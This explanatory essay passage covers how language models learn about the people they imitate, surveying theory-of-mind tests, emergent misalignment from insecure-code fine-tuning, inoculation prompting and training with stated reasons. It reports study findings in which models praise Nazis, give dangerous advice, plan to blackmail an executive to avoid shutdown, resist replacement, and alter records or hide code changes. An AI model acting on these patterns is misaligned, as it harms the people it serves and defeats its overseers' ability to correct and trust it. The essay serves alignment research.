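ROTE predicts actions without trying to identify anyone's beliefs or desires. Jha and colleagues suggest that if a belief is just a disposition to act in certain ways, then predicting the steps of somebody's decisions amounts to inferring their beliefs. That may be enough for prediction, but it doesn't help a robot decide which steps are mistakes. ROTE looks for the shortest program that fits the behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies to it. The program "take the tin at eye level" may predict Ben's shopping perfectly without containing anything about fish.

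Even so, the script could help the robot learn what Ben likes, because it implies that his shopping is weak evidence of his preferences. The robot could then look for better evidence, such as what he orders in a restaurant, where he isn't choosing from shelves.

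## What language models infer about the people they learn from

The language models inside AutoToM and ROTE learned about people by a method very close to behaviour cloning. In the first stage, pre-training, developers train a model to predict each word in a huge collection of documents from the words before it. The text so far is the situation, the writer's next word is the action, and the usual penalty is log loss. In the second stage, fine-tuning, developers often train the model on requests paired with good answers, which it learns to produce. Both kinds of text are demonstrations in the sense used here, although most of the writers never meant to teach a machine. Neither stage explicitly requires the model to work out what a writer wanted or believed.

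### Why it helps to model the author

A language model trained only to predict text may still learn to infer what writers believe. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) gives the example of a document that begins to lay out the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. Facts about vegetables are little help in predicting the rest of the document. The model will do better if it can guess what else someone with that belief would think.

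Andreas tested the idea on an imaginary encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of statements, a third believe a different set, and the rest believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article is a list of ten statements by a single unnamed author. He trained a small network on 10,000 of these articles to predict what comes next, then used a simple formula to read the type of author from the network's internal state at the fifth token. The formula identified the type correctly for 98% of new articles.

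If the two sets are equally large and don't overlap, nobody could do better after reading five statements. Such a reader would misidentify only authors who believe everything but happened to draw all five statements from one set, and they write about 1 article in 48. The network also learned to use information about the author. When Andreas set its internal state to the average for A authors, 89% of the articles it produced fitted an A author.

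He also describes a 2017 experiment by Radford and colleagues, who trained a network on the text of 82 million Amazon reviews without the star ratings. A single unit in the network predicted whether a review was positive or negative with 92% accuracy. Fixing that unit at a high or low value made the network write favourable or unfavourable reviews.

It is fairly easy to infer whether a reviewer liked a pair of trousers, and Andreas claims only that language models sometimes form partial representations of people's beliefs and aims. Still, a system designed without a model of the person it imitates may acquire one in training, because having one helps it imitate more accurately.

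### Tests of theory of mind

Language models did surprisingly well on tests that psychologists had developed for children. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) reports Kosinski's finding that a version of GPT-3.5 solved 93% of false-belief tasks, about as many as a nine-year-old. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a stricter test from Kosinski's 2024 paper. An assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote 40 new tasks, so that models couldn't have memorised them, and GPT-4 did about as well as six-year-olds. The newer model probably matched younger children because the test was harder. Strachan and colleagues also compared models with people in 2024, using a broader set of tests.

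In 2023, Ullman showed that such results could be fragile. In one standard task, somebody finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and, without looking inside, believes that it contains chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the person could see the popcorn, GPT-3.5 often still answered that the person believed it contained chocolate. The model may have learned how stories about mislabelled bags usually continue, without tracking what the person can see.

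The objection applies to any test that resembles stories in the training text, even though GPT-3.5 is an old model and a current one may well notice the transparent bag. Scores from 2025 also depend heavily on the test, as GPT-4o's did in the comparison by Zhang and colleagues.

*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) summarises a larger study by Trott and colleagues, who tested 41 models from five families in 2026. Larger models were more sensitive to what a story implied about a character's knowledge. But the statistics of language did not fully explain the same sensitivity in people, so people may be using something that text alone doesn't provide. The paper also cites an objection by Bortoletto and colleagues that the benchmarks rely on a consistency that language models lack. If a model treats a character as ignorant in one answer and well informed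 in the next, its score doesn't measure a stable view of that character's mind.

A model that scores well might also fail to use its answers when it acts. A test question draws attention to the belief that matters, but nobody will ask Ben's robot whether Ben has read the label. The robot has to think of this by itself and then buy the right tin. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) comes closer to this situation by testing whether models can plan and act to give somebody a particular belief. But for learning from demonstration, the important question is whether a model takes the demonstrator's mind into account when nobody mentions it.

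### The same code for a different reason

An experiment by Betley and colleagues (2025) comes closest to answering this. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python programs, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The users hadn't asked for flaws, and the answers didn't mention them. The model then misbehaved in conversations unrelated to programming, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) lists praise for Nazis, lies about factual questions and dangerous medical advice as examples.

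The original experiment had two controls. In one, the model trained on the same requests with secure code as the answers. In the other, the answers contained the same insecure code, but the users asked for it and gave a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class on security. Neither control produced broad misbehaviour. Betley and colleagues suggested that the teaching request made a difference because it explained the code without malicious intent.

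Dubiński and colleagues repeated the controls with GPT-4o and the newer GPT-4.1. They trained seven copies of GPT-4.1 on each dataset and asked every copy eight open-ended questions, such as what it thought about gender roles, 100 times each. Copies trained with the teaching request gave almost no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions, which confirms the original result.

The researchers then put the same questions inside a message that resembled the training requests. The message said the user was preparing class materials, the answer would contain no intentional errors, and the purpose was legitimate. GPT-4.1 now gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time. One of them was that women belong in the kitchen. The rate stayed near zero for copies trained on secure code, and was only 0.3% for GPT-4o.

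So the reason for the code greatly affected what the models learned, but in GPT-4.1 it partly hid the problem instead of preventing it. Other remedies had a similar weakness. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful conversation. The model gave misaligned answers to at most about 2% of plain questions, but to 43% when a standing instruction told it to format its answer as Python code.

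### An inference about character

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, explain the insecure-code result as an inference about character. During pre-training, a model learns to imitate many sorts of people and fictional characters. Each fine-tuning example is then evidence of which sort the assistant is. The idea resembles inverse planning, with characters in place of goals:

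P(character | request, answer) ∝ P(answer | request, character) × P(character)

Suppose the model starts with a probability of 0.01 that the assistant is malicious. A malicious assistant slips a flaw into half of its programs, and an honest one makes such a mistake once in a thousand. After one flawed program, the probability of malice is 0.005 / (0.005 + 0.00099) ≈ 0.83. If the user asked for the flaw, both assistants are about equally likely to supply it, so the probability stays at about 0.01. Training could have a similar effect without carrying out this calculation, by making some characters more likely than others.

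On this account, the fine-tuned model infers what sort of assistant gives these answers and becomes more like it. This makes it closer to the robot that watched Ben make coffee and took a cup for itself than to the one that would infer what Ben wants in order to help him.

The account also covers cases that involve no wrongdoing. Marks and colleagues mention a model that learned to use archaic names for birds and then said the United States had 38 states. A person who uses those names is more likely to be writing in the nineteenth century, so the model seems to have learned the period along with the vocabulary.

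Other evidence comes from inside the models. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the insecure-code result at OpenAI and found the same effect in models trained on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly. The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into millions of features, to find what the training had changed.

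One of the features that increased, labelled a "toxic persona", had the strongest effect on misbehaviour. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it suppressed misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes a related signal that appears before a model starts its answer and predicts whether the answer will be evil in tone. Features like these show that the models internally represent something like a bad character, but not that they formed this representation by inferring why somebody wrote the code.

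Wang and colleagues also compared training on obviously wrong advice with training on subtly wrong advice. The subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment, which would make sense if they looked more like deliberate deception. But models trained on the obvious errors also gave more absurd or satirical answers, and the researchers counted these as incoherent rather than misaligned, which may account for the difference. The misbehaviour was also easy to reverse, since 200 good examples were enough to suppress it after training on insecure code.

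### Inoculation

If a request can change what a model learns from the same code, developers can use this effect deliberately. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) train a model on examples with a short added instruction that calls for the unwanted behaviour, then remove the instruction when they test the model.

In the simplest demonstration, GPT-4.1 was trained on answers to maths questions that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinarily the model would learn both habits. When every example came with an instruction to always speak Spanish, the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. Adding the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to training examples of insecure code removed nearly all the broad misbehaviour that this training otherwise produced.

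The meaning of the instruction mattered. A version saying that the model's code often had a subtle error worked, but a similarly worded placebo saying only that users often asked for code did not. This is good evidence that the instruction does more than give the examples a recognisable label, since the placebo would have done that too.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction explains away a malicious intention that the model "perceives" in the data. They also give a plainer explanation, in which the instruction works by making the flawed code less surprising and the model doesn't need to infer any intentions. For example, if a model gives the flawed code a probability of 0.01 without the instruction and 0.9 with it, the log loss is much lower with the instruction, so training puts much less pressure on the model to change.

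This explanation still depends on what the model learned from people earlier, because an instruction to be malicious makes bad code less surprising only if the model already associates malice with bad code. But the model may not need to reason about the person who wrote these particular examples.

Any account based on intentions has trouble explaining the results from one of their datasets. Its answers express unusual tastes in art, music and books, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. These tastes harm nobody, but training on them still produced some broad misalignment, which the instruction about malice reduced. Perhaps the model associates odd tastes with characters who like to provoke people. But if harmless tastes can count as evidence of malice, the theory needs an independent way to predict what the model will treat as malicious.

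### A familiar pattern in a familiar place

The alternative is that training strengthens a pattern of bad answers and the context affects where it appears. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, present the strongest evidence for this. They measured how far each of 822 test prompts was from the average training example in the original model's internal representations. They then fine-tuned the model and had another language model score how evil its answers were.

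The closer a prompt was to the training examples, the more evil the answer tended to be. The average rank correlation between distance and evilness was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. The same content also produced 52.5% less misalignment on average when the examples looked like code than when they looked like requests for advice. A model that had simply become an evil character would probably be evil more evenly, as it was when the researchers just instructed it to be evil.

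But distance helps to explain where the bad behaviour appears, not why it occurs. The secure-code control used the same requests as the insecure dataset, so the test questions are equally far from the requests in both, yet only the insecure answers made the models misbehave. The correlations also depend on the accuracy of the scores, which agreed moderately well with human ratings (a correlation of about 0.6).

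Dubiński and colleagues found another sign of shallow learning when they tried to inoculate GPT-4.1 against adopting the persona of Hitler. During training, an instruction told the model to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Afterwards, the successfully inoculated models almost never identified as Hitler without an instruction, but did so nearly every time they were given the training instruction. Many also did so when told never to adopt any unexpected characters, which means the opposite but shares most of the same words. A person who understood the purpose of the first instruction would not make this mistake.

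*Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) describes a similar failure that starts from good examples. A model learns behaviour that is right in one context and repeats it in another where it does harm, because its internal representations of the two contexts are similar. The model hasn't learned from the examples what made the behaviour right.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) traces the features behind misalignment to web documents about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents didn't reliably make models misbehave, but fine-tuning on questions and answers derived from them did. This could be because an answer in the assistant's own voice is much stronger evidence of what the assistant is like than a story about a villain, or because the questions and answers look more like the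 test.

The placebo and the secure-code control show that models respond to what an answer implies about whoever would give it, not just to its format. But the opposite instruction and the effect of distance show that models often store what they learn in a way that depends on superficial cues. This behaviour may count as inferring a rough character or aim, which would put it near the goals level of modelling. None of these experiments requires a model to track what the author believed.

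### Examples with and without reasons

A developer doesn't have to leave the model to infer why the assistant in an example behaves well, because the example can include the reason. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compared examples with and without reasons. Their tests put a model in charge of a task and gave it a chance to commit blackmail, sabotage a rival's research or frame somebody for a crime.

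In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant faced a temptation similar to those in the test and didn't give in. This reduced the model's average rate of misbehaviour from 22% to 15%, a small improvement given how closely the examples resembled the test.

They then added an instruction to think carefully about ethics, honesty and human oversight, produced new answers to the same kind of scenario, and removed the instruction before training. In these answers, the assistant still didn't give in, but it discussed its values and obligations more. After training on these examples, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1%.

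| Training examples for Claude Sonnet 4 | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| No extra examples | 22% |
| An assistant that resists temptation | 15% |
| An assistant that resists and explains why | about 3% |
| The same, with nearly three times the data | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | about 1% |

In the last row's examples, the assistant gives thoughtful advice to a user with an ethical problem, but never faces temptation itself. This dataset was 28 times smaller than the one in the row above, but the model trained on it did as well on the tests and better on a wider assessment of its behaviour.

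The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the reasons. The new instruction may have improved the answers in other ways, and when the researchers skipped the step where Claude rewrote its advice to fit Anthropic's principles, the rate rose to 19%. Including reasons also gives the model more text to copy. A system could learn to produce good explanations and act consistently with them without understanding either in a deeper sense.

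In a cleaner test, Li, Wichers and colleagues (*Model Spec Midtraining*, 2026) trained two copies of a Llama model on documents about an assistant's cheese preferences. One copy's documents attributed the preferences to a concern for affordability, and the other's attributed them to a fondness for American things. Both copies were then fine-tuned on the same conversations, in which the assistant preferred, for instance, cream cheese to Brie. The first copy went on to prefer affordable art, clothes and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics and culture.

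The cheese preferences fit both values, just as Ben's lunches fit both a man who loves cake and a man who is tempted by it. The researchers gave the models the right explanation, so the models did not have to find it in the behaviour. This agrees with Armstrong and Mindermann's result. It is also an example of Armstrong's optimistic scenario, in which a machine gets the missing assumptions from text, although somebody still has to write the right explanation.

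Li and colleagues also tested the method in scenarios where a model finds out that its company may replace it. In Qwen2.5-32B, documents about the intended values followed by example conversations reduced misbehaviour from 68% to 5%. Examples that included the assistant's reasoning, without the documents, reduced it only to 48%. In the newer Qwen3-32B, the rate fell from 54% to 7% with the documents and to 14% with the reasoning examples alone.

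Much of this advantage may come from learning faster. With as many as 80,000 conversations, examples with reasoning caught up on Qwen3-32B, and both methods brought misbehaviour close to zero. Adding more detailed rules to the documents and explaining the values behind the rules both improved the models' behaviour, but explanations were better at stopping models from twisting a rule to justify something harmful. On Qwen2.5-32B, explanations reduced this from 20% to 2%, while extra rules reduced it to 12%.

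Stories can also supply reasons. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about Anthropic's principles and on fiction in which an AI behaves well and the narrator describes its thinking. The model's rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although few if any of the stories involved blackmail. They think the blackmail came largely from pre-training, where the model had absorbed expectations about AI from science fiction. This fits part of Russell's claim about imitation. A forum post, *Constitutional midtraining content presence drives alignment*, also reports that models trained on a statement of principles did better than a control at every later stage of training.

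All of this concerns what developers want an assistant to value, which they can write down. Ben's values are harder to write down, because he may not know why he lays out the second napkin, and any reason he gives may be wrong.

### Understanding people and serving them

A system that correctly infers what Ben wants may still not use that to help him get it. If it infers that he never reads labels, it could read them for him, or it could help a shop sell him its most profitable tin by placing it at eye level.

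*Combining Theory of Mind and Kindness for Self-Supervised Human-AI Alignment* (Hewson, 2024) argues that AI systems need a theory of mind to understand human values, but warns that inferring people's thoughts "could end up working against us". A system whose real aim was to gain influence could use those inferences to seem helpful while pursuing that aim. Hewson therefore wants to give AI a separate motive of kindness, which he defines as maximising the expected future reward of everyone it knows about.

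This definition makes the motive depend on the inference, so a kind system with a bad model of Ben would work hard to give him the wrong things. Hewson also assumes, as a starting point, that other people's rewards and ways of acting resemble the system's own. That may be reasonable between two people, but a machine that doesn't eat has little basis for inferring what someone wants for supper. The proposal also doesn't specify how to weigh one person's reward against another's.

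Kutasov and colleagues provide some evidence that a model can understand what matters to a person without being motivated to act in that person's interest. In their blackmail scenario, a model learns from company emails that an executive called Kyle is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. One sample of a model's reasoning includes a plan to use the affair as leverage, even though the model recognises that this could be blackmail. The plan works only if Kyle fears exposure, so the model needs at least a rough idea of what matters to him.

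After training on the advice examples, a model considered the same plan and noted that the evidence could destroy Kyle's marriage. It then rejected the plan as manipulative and accepted the shutdown. It seems to have understood Kyle's position at least as well as before, but it treated the harm to him as a reason against blackmail. Both samples are illustrations the researchers chose, so they don't show how often models reason either way.

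Better results in these scenarios don't guarantee better behaviour elsewhere. A later post on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog reports substantial progress on the blackmail tests, but also worrying behaviour in a wider range of simulated jobs. Agents altered records, hid a change to some code, mislabelled a transcript and coached a human proxy. An agent can falsify a record without thinking about anyone in particular, but coaching a person would be hard without some idea of what that person knows and is willing to do.
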